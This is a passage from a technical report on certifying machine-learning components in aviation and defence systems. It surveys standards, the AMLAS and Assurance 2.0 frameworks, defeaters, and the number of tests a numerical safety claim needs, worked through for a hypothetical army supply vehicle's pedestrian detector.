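Industry began work on a common standard in 2019 through a joint committee of SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards. The committee first reviewed the existing standards, and SAE International published the review as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The new standard will be called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

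The standard is behind schedule. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, gave a publication target of June 2026 and reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In June, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed the standard as under development. As of late October, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, showed it as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

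The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft as well as air traffic equipment on the ground. Its limits, as SAE International and EUROCAE described them in August 2025, are these:

- It stops at level C. If the hazard assessment gives a component level A or B, the developer cannot use the standard.
- It covers only supervised learning, in which people supply the correct answer for each training example. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, has to wait for the second issue.
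- The component must not keep learning in service.
- Information security and human factors are out of scope.

The first limit is a problem for the supply vehicles because a failure that could kill one pedestrian fits most naturally at level B, although aviation's scale concerns aircraft. A separate, conventional way of triggering the brakes might justify a lower level for the detector, but EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is part of a larger system.

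EASA is developing its own rules in parallel, and they started from similar limits. It initially accepts only learned components below level B that were trained offline with supervised learning. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (EASA, 2026). The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported that these also cover unsupervised learning, in which the training examples come without answers. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for *Navigating the Runway*, that updates must be controlled and documented, with no learning during operations. In June 2026, EASA released a third issue of its concept paper for comment, adding reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in August, and developers should treat these additions as exploratory.

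### Two regulators, two kinds of evidence

The two regulators agree that existing standards leave gaps, and both want to start with frozen networks in less critical jobs. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. Its first approvals will cover only learned AI. The supply vehicles' detector is learned AI because it is frozen before each release.

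EASA wants to issue general guidance before approving systems, while the FAA works out what evidence is needed on individual projects. In one early project, Collins developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. It described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show compliance. Level D was also the easiest place to start, since DO-178C requires neither low-level requirements nor structural coverage at that level. The project shows that a regulator can approve a neural network, but it resolves little about the levels where DO-178C and neural networks conflict.

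The deeper disagreement is about ARP6983. The FAA worries that the draft emphasizes the development process too much and the finished model too little. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA wants applicants to write requirements for measurable characteristics of the model and then show that the installed system meets them. The characteristics include the expected error, the confidence in that estimate, the effect of small input changes, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The committee, however, describes its standard as performance-based. EASA's main worry is the timetable, because it needs the standard for rules that the EU's AI Act requires.

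The paper favours neither regulator and calls on both to endorse a common standard, accept each other's findings where possible and run joint trial projects, since manufacturers would otherwise have to certify the same product twice. The three authors' employers have an obvious interest in avoiding that cost. For a British supplier, though, the FAA's question is more useful, because the Ministry of Defence generally prefers evidence about the product.

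### Three properties and a runway

The FAA and NASA have also been considering a way round DO-178C for software that does not fit it. Under this approach, called Overarching Properties, a developer argues that a product has three properties:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what people want from the product.
- Correctness: the product does what the definition requires, in foreseeable operating conditions.
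- Innocuity: any part of the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Paul and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, tried this on a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the centre of the runway after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds a neural network through a filter that rejects images unlike the training data. A flight management system combines the three estimates and commands the autopilot. The researchers assumed level A, two levels above the draft standard's limit.

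The researchers had the most trouble with innocuity. In ordinary software, a reviewer can look for code that serves no requirement, but nobody can identify the surplus part of a neural network. So they ask the developer to list every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to counter each one with a requirement on either the component or whatever receives its output. For example, the flight management system must announce a failure if the three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

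This is a sensible substitute, but it has gaps. The researchers concede that it is hard to prove the list of failures is complete. The disagreement rule would also miss an error that all three networks make together, which is quite likely in the dark if they are copies of the same network. The supporting data are thin. All the images came from a simulator and showed one runway from a camera on the right wing, although the system also has cameras on the nose and the left wing. The study, which is not FAA policy, therefore offers a form of argument, and someone still has to gather the evidence for it. That form would suit a British safety case because each claim rests on stated premises that a critic can challenge one by one.

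### Secrecy, decoys and frequent updates

De Cacqueray and colleagues found that they could apply learning assurance to both of their military systems, and that the difficulties came from the military setting. Armed forces keep missions secret, so a customer may not tell the supplier exactly where and how it will use the equipment. The supplier may then define the wrong operating domain, collect the wrong images and test against the wrong requirements, and the system may still score well on those tests. Secrecy also makes real footage scarce. De Cacqueray and colleagues suggest involving the customer in the training and generating synthetic images. The customer's help is more important, because synthetic images cannot correct a mistaken operating domain.

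The paper's second system is an uncrewed aircraft that looks for vehicles, weapons and military buildings in infrared images, while an enemy tries to fool its network with decoys and jammers. The sample requirements put decoys in 10 per cent of the images in most data sets and in 40 per cent of those for the robustness test. This helps prepare the network for known decoys, but the enemy can soon build a new kind. The paper therefore predicts more frequent updates than in civil aviation, each of which may need a new round of certification, and suggests that the draft standard may need adjusting to allow faster updates.

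The paper assigns this system level E, for which DO-178C has no objectives, because the network passes its findings to a human operator who makes the decisions. It still recommends learning assurance, for the sake of the mission. The choice of level E is open to question, and a British safety case might well start from a different hazard, in which the network labels a civilian lorry a missile launcher and an operator with only seconds to decide agrees. The resulting deaths would be unintended harm, which Def Stan 00-056 covers. Level E is reasonable only if the operator has the time and information to catch such errors, and EASA warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

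### What a military case can borrow

A vendor of the supply vehicles could use learning assurance now by proposing EASA's concept paper or the draft standard as part of its method. Like any choice outside the ministry's list of three, this one would need an independent check and the accountable person's agreement.

The links from requirements to data conditions and test scores would give the supplier a practical version of the "alternative arguments" that the Ministry of Defence asks for when ordinary tracing fails. Records of data and training would fill much of the information set. The checks after installation would close a gap that a supplier in a hurry might overlook.

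Learning assurance cannot supply the safety claim itself, because it checks only whether the component meets the performance requirement set by the system engineers, and that requirement could be too weak. A developer could satisfy every objective with a detector that misses one person in 1,000, ten times the fleet's limit, if the specification allowed it. The military safety case has to justify the permitted miss rate from the hazard, show that the test conditions match the tracks, and close the military delta, which here includes deliberate deception.

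A goal-based standard does not forbid a supplier from using the same methods for components more critical than level C, but the supplier could not cite the civil standard as support. The industry committee, which included regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for levels A and B. An accountable person who accepts learning assurance as sufficient for a detector that can cause deaths would be going further than civil aviation has been willing to go, and should expect the safety case to include a justification.

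## How published frameworks build a safety argument for machine learning

Learning assurance gives a supplier records and test scores for a learned component, but the supplier still has to use them to argue for a safety claim. Several groups have published frameworks for making that argument. The University of York released the first version of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in February 2021, and the Military Aviation Authority now points developers to York's work. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole method. AMLAS is meant mainly for components that engineers train on labelled examples before delivery, such as the supply vehicles' detector.

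### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS has six stages, which engineers work through while they develop the component, returning to an earlier stage whenever a result calls for it. At the end of each stage, they use the documents they have just produced to fill in a template for part of the safety argument, drawn in Goal Structuring Notation. Together the six parts form the safety case for the component.

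| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The system's safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | The safety requirements that fall to the component | The component meets those requirements in the stated environment |
| Requirements | The component's safety requirements and the same descriptions | Measurable requirements on performance and robustness; results of checking them | The measurable requirements keep the intent of the original ones |
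| Data | The measurable requirements | Data requirements and their justification; separate data for development, internal tests and verification; a log of where the data came from | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| Learning | The measurable requirements; development and internal test data | The model; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The developers chose and trained the model suitably |
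| Verification | The model; the measurable requirements; data kept away from its developers | Test results, sometimes with mathematical proofs; a justification of the data | The model meets its requirements on new inputs |
| Deployment | The model; a specification of the onboard computer; an integration test plan | A log of assumptions; a check of the computer; integration test results | The component still meets its safety requirements inside the system |

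The scoping claim is at the top, and the other five claims support it. The scoping claim comes with a written assumption that someone has already found the right safety requirements. If the system engineers overlooked a hazard, the vehicle could be dangerous even after every stage succeeded.

### A detector of stop signs

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a car that must obey stop signs. Their figures are sample requirements, and the paper includes no tests of a real detector.

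In scoping, engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing by the number of signs the car will pass gives the permitted chance of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the car has several chances to notice it, but it must do so early enough to brake comfortably. This leads to three requirements:

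- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The chance of reporting a sign that does not exist is below 1 per cent in each frame.
- The detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

False alarms matter because another driver may run into a car that stops for no reason. The 95 per cent has to hold for each sign separately, because a detector that saw nineteen signs in every frame and never saw the twentieth would also average 95 per cent. The car would then drive past one stop sign in twenty. The supply vehicles' target avoids this problem because it counts encounters with people instead of frames.

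Next, engineers translate these requirements into a measure that machine learning developers use. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are right, and how well its boxes fit the signs. AMLAS also calls for a justification that a model with this score meets the three original requirements, but the example's threshold does not ensure that it does. For one kind of sign, average precision is the area under a curve of precision (the share of reports that are right) against recall (the share of signs found). A detector that finds 90 per cent of the signs, places them perfectly and never raises a false alarm would therefore pass with a score of 0.90, despite failing the original requirement to find 95 per cent. The developers would have to raise the threshold or add a separate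 limit on missed signs.

The score must also hold as conditions change. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the data requirements include images of every one that can occur. At 100 images per combination, the full set would need 172,800.

AMLAS has engineers judge the data on relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. In the example, the images come from Germany and from a different camera. The engineers remove signs that British roads do not have, argue that the two cameras are comparable, train the people who label the images and spot-check their work. They find too few images of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. These shortcuts are reasonable, and because they are written down, a critic can challenge them, for example by asking whether synthetic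 rain hides a sign the way real rain does.

For the learning stage, the developers start from YOLO, a widely used object detector, and reuse a network from a self-driving truck to save time. They train many candidates, test them on the internal data, and weigh missed signs against false alarms to choose among those that pass.

Verification has to be independent of the developers. The verifiers look for realistic cases likely to make the model fail, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. They also use a tool called DeepCert to find how much fog pushes the model's score below 0.90. In the illustrative plot this happens at 0.5 on the tool's scale, so the engineers can argue that the model is robust to fog if the car normally meets less fog than this. The verification data deliberately over-represents hard cases, so the raw score on it does not estimate performance in service. Mathematical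 proof can sometimes show that small changes to an image will not change the model's answer, but current methods do not work on many networks of industrial size.

Finally, the car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's values less precisely, so the engineers repeat the verification on that computer. They also log their assumptions about sensors and surroundings and plan how to notice when these stop being true. In one medical project, such follow-up showed that a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer could correctly report a tumour but mark too little of the affected tissue. The designers had missed this hazard, and the team had to reopen its hazard analysis.

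AMLAS specifies what kinds of evidence to produce but not how much. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), who include several of the method's developers, concede in *The Safety of Autonomy* that their approach "is not precise about the level of evidence needed". A supplier could therefore complete all six stages with a test set far too small to support the claim.

### An argument for the supply vehicle's detector

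The detector needs enough distance to be useful, so a compact argument for it should include the brakes:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose that the vehicle travels at 30 km/h (8.3 metres per second), takes 0.7 seconds to respond and slows by 2 metres per second every second. It then needs 5.8 + 17.4 metres, or about 23. With these invented figures, the argument might run as follows:

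- Claim: on the stated tracks, by day and at dusk, the detector fails to trigger a stop in time for fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the people the vehicle meets.
- Requirement: this limit follows from the fleet's target of fewer than one collision per 10,000 hours, at one encounter an hour. Detecting people at 30 metres is soon enough, because the vehicle can stop in 23.
- Data: the training and test images cover every condition on a list that soldiers who know the tracks helped to write.
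- Performance: the frozen detector stays within the limit in trials on tracks that its developers never used.
- Installation: the detector performs as well on the vehicle's own computer, and a conventional check stops the vehicle if the camera is dirty or the light is too poor.

Each line sounds plausible, so a reviewer needs a way to challenge it. A defeater is a stated reason why a step in a safety argument might fail, which the people making the argument must answer or openly accept. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the London consultancy Adelard, built defeaters into argument templates that Dstl paid for. They distinguish a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to think a claim false, from an undercutting one, which is a reason to doubt it. Film of the detector missing a man at dusk could rebut the performance claim. Evidence that the test images came from the same drives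 as the training images could undercut it, because the claim might still be true but the scores would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

| Defeater | Why the argument might fail | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The busy village | With ten encounters an hour, the limit tightens to 1 miss in 100,000 | Count people on each route beforehand, and bar the vehicles from routes with more than one encounter an hour |
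| Wet clay | If wet clay halves the deceleration, the vehicle needs about 41 metres to stop | Test the brakes with a full load, and limit speed on wet clay to 25 km/h, which cuts the distance to 29 metres |
| The shared drive | Nearly identical frames from one drive are in both the training and the test data | Reserve whole tracks and days for testing, and have the auditor check the split |
| The missing poncho | The detector overlooks a kind of person whom nobody put on the list | Have soldiers from outside the project try to get past the detector, then test each weakness they find on several hundred people |

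The answers to two of these defeaters change the claim itself by restricting the routes and the speed. That is often cheaper than more testing, and it gives the commander a limit that is easy to follow. The poncho is harder to deal with, because the soldiers may find it but cannot prove that they have found every case like it. This leaves an assurance deficit, a gap between the confidence the claim requires and the confidence the evidence provides. The supplier should record the deficit and let the accountable person decide whether to accept it.

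### What the other frameworks add

The Adelard templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a learned sensor and later changes to the system. AMLAS gives users blanks to fill in, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues describe their templates as scaffolding and expect users to do much of the thinking. Besides defeaters, the templates' main addition is an argument for a conventional monitor that watches the learned component. AMLAS calls for monitoring but largely leaves the design of such safeguards to the system engineers.

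Two workshops, with officials from the Ministry of Defence and Dstl and experts from the United States and Germany, helped to produce the defeaters. One defeater is that a sensor and the device guarding it may have difficulty in the same situations. According to a calculation in the templates, if five sensors each detect 90 per cent of objects and fail independently, a majority vote detects 99.1 per cent. But if the training data for all five lacked a certain kind of object, all five may miss it, and the vote would not help.

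The templates draw on Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts. Each step in the argument makes a vague claim precise, replaces a claim with an equivalent one, splits a claim into parts, calculates something or brings in evidence. A "side claim" explains why a step is valid. In the supply vehicle's argument, for example, the supplier treats people in the trials as a substitute for people on the tracks. Much of the case depends on the side claim that the two groups look and behave sufficiently alike.

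Assurance 2.0 also has a stopping rule, which AMLAS lacks. Authors keep trying to refute the case until no credible new information would overturn it. This standard is demanding, but a supplier with a deadline might decide too early that it had met it. Chen and colleagues, of the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, argue that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to check that authors have covered every topic, and that people who build cases by hand struggle to keep up with a fast-changing system. They also criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work.

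AMLAS starts from the assumption that someone has already found the right safety requirements, and York's own researchers have worked on that earlier step. McDermid and colleagues place AMLAS inside a larger process called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), which covers the whole vehicle. Its eight phases include describing where the vehicle will operate, identifying hazardous scenarios, and defining how the vehicle should stay safe in them. Another phase covers operation outside the intended conditions. For example, a driverless truck that runs into unexpected fog has nobody on board to take over, so the designers need a plan for it.

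Two further analyses connect SACE to AMLAS. In one, engineers look for errors in how the vehicle perceives its surroundings. In the other, they look for decisions that would be bad even if its perception were perfect. For example, a supply vehicle might detect a man lying on the track and swerve into a ditch where other people are sheltering, and no improvement to the detector would prevent that. York has a separate process for ethical questions, such as who benefits from the system and who bears the risk.

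The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, lists objectives and lets users arrange the argument as they like. Its Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group, or SASWG (2022), set 19 objectives for the computation and 11 for the architecture around it, plus others for the whole platform. Several cover matters that AMLAS mostly leaves to other guidance, such as hardware faults, records for accident investigators, and training for users and maintainers. The objectives on deliberate attack are probably the most valuable to a military buyer. They cover attackers who tamper with training data or learn how to make a vehicle stop or turn.

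Unlike DO-178C, SASWG does not let developers of less critical systems drop objectives, though they can put less effort into each. But the list uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable", which users must interpret and justify, so the objectives again do not specify how much evidence is needed. The group judged in 2022 that its objectives were not yet "proven through use". SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) has the same aim and still relies on those two words.

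A supplier with only months available could not follow all of this guidance. It could sensibly use AMLAS for the detector, SACE's scenarios for the vehicle, and defeaters for both, then check for omissions against the SASWG list.

### Experience in defence

Little has been published about using these frameworks in defence. Before the Adelard work, Dstl commissioned a study led by the engineering firm Frazer-Nash. In *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that use Machine Learning*, McCloskey, Allsopp and Carter (2019) presented nine argument templates and five principles, which closely match the first five objectives of Def Stan 00-055. They contrasted the failure rates claimed in safety cases for high-integrity systems, between one in 100,000 hours and one in a billion hours, with the performance of a good AI program, which might be 95 per cent accurate on a standard test. When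 they presented the work in Stockholm in May 2019, they were still looking for projects to demonstrate it on.

The most recent example is a talk that Rajiv Murali, a product safety engineer at Thales UK, gave at an undersea defence conference on 14 April 2026. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) covers machine learning that interprets images from ships' cameras and similar sensors. Its framework aligns assurance with AMLAS and makes it stricter as people move from approving the system's actions to only supervising them. The framework includes health monitoring and watchdogs, which are devices that step in when a program stops responding. It also uses two established approaches to finding hazards, one for malfunctions and one for equipment that works as designed in conditions that do not suit it. The talk is evidence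 that a large defence supplier is using AMLAS, but the conference programme gives no results to show how well it works.

A maritime example from 2025 is hypothetical. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, consider a crewless vessel that uses a neural network to recognise other ships and obstacles in camera images. Groom is a former head of Britain's Defence Maritime Regulator. They argue that AMLAS is not yet tailored to the highest integrity levels and turn instead to IEC TR 5469, a technical report that extends the general safety standard IEC 61508 to AI. It divides AI technology into three classes:

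- Class 1: developers can use existing safety standards in full.
- Class 2: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that fill the gap.
- Class 3: nobody knows of methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

The vessel's network is in Class 2 because it does not learn at sea and the vessel also has radar. Barker and colleagues work through one property, how well developers can specify what the network should do. Their table covers the amount and type of data, the labelling policy and the use of independent labellers. It calls for a minimum number of labellers but does not give the number. Like the York researchers, they provide a good list of things to check but do not set the pass marks. They suggest starting with close human control in a narrow set of conditions and relaxing both as evidence builds up, which would suit the supply vehicles well.

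Civil users have got further with AMLAS. One team applied the whole method to a satellite system that detects wildfires. Another, which included none of the method's developers, applied it to an emergency braking system that protects pedestrians, which is similar to the supply vehicle's detector. A medical team used it for a program that recommends doses of fluids and drugs for sepsis, and found the early stages hardest because doctors and engineers first had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment. Paterson and colleagues treat these studies as some evidence that the method is applicable. They are still studying how feasible it is and how well it produces a clear safety case.

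### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

The main objection to safety cases, which applies to all these frameworks, is confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised this objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Engineers whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety and interpret doubtful results generously. Leveson argued that they should try to show that the system is unsafe, because they would then look for different evidence and interpret it differently.

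On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review of the loss, reported in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, and had treated the safety case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left roughly 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

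Machine learning could make the temptation worse, because a few weeks of successful demonstrations can convince a team that a detector works, and they are much weaker evidence than thirty years of flying. Every blank in AMLAS is also for a positive statement, such as that the data are sufficient or that the model satisfies a requirement. Verifiers are supposed to gather data with "an adversarial mindset", but a team that wants to finish can fill in the blanks without adopting one.

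Defenders of safety cases reply that the fault lies in how people write them. With defeaters, the writers must record how each step might be wrong, which makes Leveson's search for danger part of the case. An independent auditor can then raise doubts that the writers missed or chose not to mention.

This reply is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, the defence research company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. An independent reviewer does little good without the time, skill and inclination to examine the work. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters inconsistently and often fail to record how they found or resolved them. A supplier could therefore game an audit by listing many easy doubts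 and answering them all to appear thorough.

Their remedy is a standard card for each defeater. It records who raised the doubt and when, which part of the system it affects, why it matters, how the team answered it and what risk remains. An auditor could then see that every doubt about the supply vehicles came from the supplier's own staff in the week before the review. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems and left user studies to future work. This shows that people can fill in the cards, but not that the cards improve safety. Chen and colleagues still count confirmation bias among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. A fair test would be to plant known faults in several safety cases and compare how many reviewers find with and without defeaters. Until someone runs such a test, the case for defeaters rests mostly on common sense. That is probably reason enough to use them,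 since they take little work, provided that outsiders write some of them.

### General-purpose models

A supplier might also buy a general-purpose language model, a network that is trained on vast amounts of text and can attempt almost any written task. On the supply vehicles, it could turn a commander's typed order, such as "take the northern track and keep away from the market", into a route. Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is not primarily concerned with such models. A general-purpose language model accepts any text, so it has no bounded operating domain of its own, and the buyer usually cannot inspect its training data.

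Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* why older forms of safety case fit AI models badly. Developers discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, and its behaviour may change with the wording of a request. Testers often have no agreed right answer to mark its output against. The company that owns the model may change it without telling the buyer, so a supplier cannot assume that the version it tested is the one in use.

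Lee and colleagues offer a classification of claims, arguments and evidence, and reusable patterns for four common problems: finding out what a model can do, judging it when there is no agreed right answer, handling updates, and deciding whether a risk is below a threshold. When there is no agreed right answer, the supplier can argue that the model is no worse than whatever it replaces. For the route planner, the supplier would compare its routes with those of the soldiers who plan them now. This is practical, but the paper notes that such baselines have often never been certified. If nobody knows how often the soldiers send a truck through a crowded market, matching their performance is little evidence that the planner is safe. The paper's case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, where a mistake is unlikely to kill anyone, so it provides little evidence about whether the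 patterns would satisfy a military safety auditor.

A supplier who tried to take the route planner through AMLAS would get stuck partway:

- Scoping and requirements: the supplier can do both for the narrow task of planning routes, for example by requiring that no route enters a closed area.
- Data: the supplier cannot show that the training data are relevant, complete, accurate or balanced without access to them.
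- Learning: the design log and internal test results belong to the model's maker, so the supplier has no evidence for this claim unless the maker hands them over.
- Verification: the supplier can write new orders and check the routes. Published test questions are less useful because the model may have seen them in training, and mathematical proof is out of reach for a network of this size.
- Deployment: the supplier can test a fixed copy on its own computers. If the model runs on the maker's computers, the maker can change it after the tests.

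The two missing stages would give some reason to expect good behaviour beyond the test cases. Without them, the supplier has only test results on a sample of orders, for a model that accepts an unlimited variety. The planner, working alone, would probably fall into Class 3 of the classification that Barker and colleagues use, and they advise against using Class 3 technology alone for safety functions. The supplier could make a much stronger case for a conventional program that checks every proposed route against a map and rejects any that enters a closed area.

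## How much testing a numerical safety claim needs

None of these frameworks specifies how much evidence is enough. When a safety claim contains a number, a short statistical calculation can at least give the smallest test that would support it. That test is often longer than a buyer in a hurry has planned.

### A test with no failures

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of r per hour, and that what happens in one hour has no effect on the next. Its chance of running for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below r makes the test so long that a system failing at r would get through it only 5 times in 100:

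e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ r = 2.996 ÷ r, or about 3 ÷ r

Showing that a system fails less than once per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a failure. For 99 per cent confidence, the multiplier is 4.6 instead of 3. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives tables with the same multipliers. Ladkin and Littlewood wrote the paper because they found IEC 61508's advice on judging software by its operating record sparse and sometimes misleading.

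Missiles and fuses work in separate trials, so hours are the wrong unit. If each trial fails with probability p, the tester needs n trials without a failure:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Claimed chance of failure per trial | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | 44 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
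| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Solving the same equation for p with n = 20 shows that a missile with 20 flawless live firings could still fail on up to 14 per cent of shots, or about one in seven. *Reliability Test Planning Guidance*, from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, gives as a sample requirement a fuse that works more than 90 per cent of the time. Demonstrating even that modest reliability takes 29 firings without a failure.

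The 95 per cent means that a system worse than the claim would probably have failed the test. It is not the chance that this particular system meets the claim, which also depends on how good the system was likely to be before testing.

### Testing the twenty vehicles

The supply vehicles' target is fewer than one collision per 10,000 hours, so the test needs about 29,960 hours without a collision. At 160 hours a day, the fleet would take 187 days, and nobody could change the detector during that time.

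If the supplier replaces the model every 30 days and hours from earlier versions do not count, each version gets only 4,800 hours. Those hours can support a claim no stronger than about one collision per 1,600 hours, and a fleet with that rate would hit someone every ten days on average. To support the full claim within a month, the army would need 125 vehicles.

One collision during the test doesn't have to end it, but the total rises. The tester now needs a test in which a system at the limit would have at most one failure only 5 times in 100:

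e^(−rT) × (1 + rT) = 0.05, so T = 4.74 ÷ r

For the fleet, that is about 47,440 hours, or 297 days. A second collision would raise the total to about 63,000 hours. The tester should set these rules before the test starts, because deciding to carry on after a failure gives a bad system another chance to pass. If the team planned to stop at 29,960 hours but extends the test to 47,440 after one collision, a fleet exactly at the limit passes 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5.

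A good detector can also fail the test. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* distinguishes the risk of accepting a bad system from the risk of rejecting a good one. A fleet with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 29,960 hours without a collision. At a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74 per cent. A supplier who wants to pass first time therefore needs a detector much better than the contract requires.

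The vehicles spend most of those 187 days driving on empty track, since each meets one person an hour. The supplier could stage the encounters instead. If each takes two minutes, 29,956 of them need about 1,000 vehicle hours, which the fleet could complete in just over six working days. Butler and Finelli describe the same shortcut for systems that receive few inputs in service and that testers can run quickly.

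Encounters count as separate trials only if their results are independent. A hundred soldiers who each walk in front of the vehicles 300 times provide 30,000 encounters, but if one soldier's uniform is hard to detect, it may be hard to detect all 300 times. In the extreme case, where the result depends entirely on who is walking, the test amounts to 100 trials and supports a claim no stronger than one miss in 34 encounters. The supplier therefore needs many different people, clothes, tracks and times of day, which costs much more than repeating the same walk.

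Camera frames have the same problem. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), advice to Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, examines programs that track pedestrians through video. The best program it lists detected people in about 76 per cent of their appearances. If its misses had been independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing someone in ten consecutive frames would have been below one in a million. In fact, it lost 22 per cent of the people for more than four-fifths of the time they were in view. The programs are old, but a supplier of any detector still cannot assume that a person missed in one frame will be caught in the next.

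### Rates that testing cannot reach

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered a system that was allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing. Waiting for the first failure would take over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

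Some engineers had hoped to avoid this by removing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first bug was removed, and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Butler and Finelli calculated that, on that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

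Running several versions of a program and letting them vote does not avoid the problem either. The calculated failure rate is very low if the versions fail independently, but testing cannot establish that they do. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will probably show no joint failure, even though that rate might be a thousand times higher than independence implies. In a well-known experiment, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

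The same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, gave a rule that is easy to remember. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a system and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure should put its chance of surviving another t hours at:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for any length of time without a failure therefore has an even chance of running that long again without one. A supply vehicle model that has completed its 30 days without a collision has a 50 per cent chance of completing another 30 without one, but only a 32 per cent chance of completing 10,000 hours.

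Littlewood and Strigini also showed diminishing returns in a command and control system that engineers debugged during testing. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing reveals frequent faults early, so each later repair removes a rarer fault and improves the system less. A supplier who retrains a detector after every miss should expect similar diminishing returns, and each retraining may also create a new fault.

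These results apply to extreme targets, so they don't mean that testing can never support a safety claim. Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, and moderately reliable if its failure rate is between that and once in 1,000 hours. The vehicles' target lies in the moderate range, so testing it is slow but possible. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because designing for protection from the enemy conflicts with designing for safety.

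The civil standards leave the supplier some freedom here. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard sets a reliability target for a safety function but does not require anyone to demonstrate the reliability of the function's software.

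### Counting evidence from before the test

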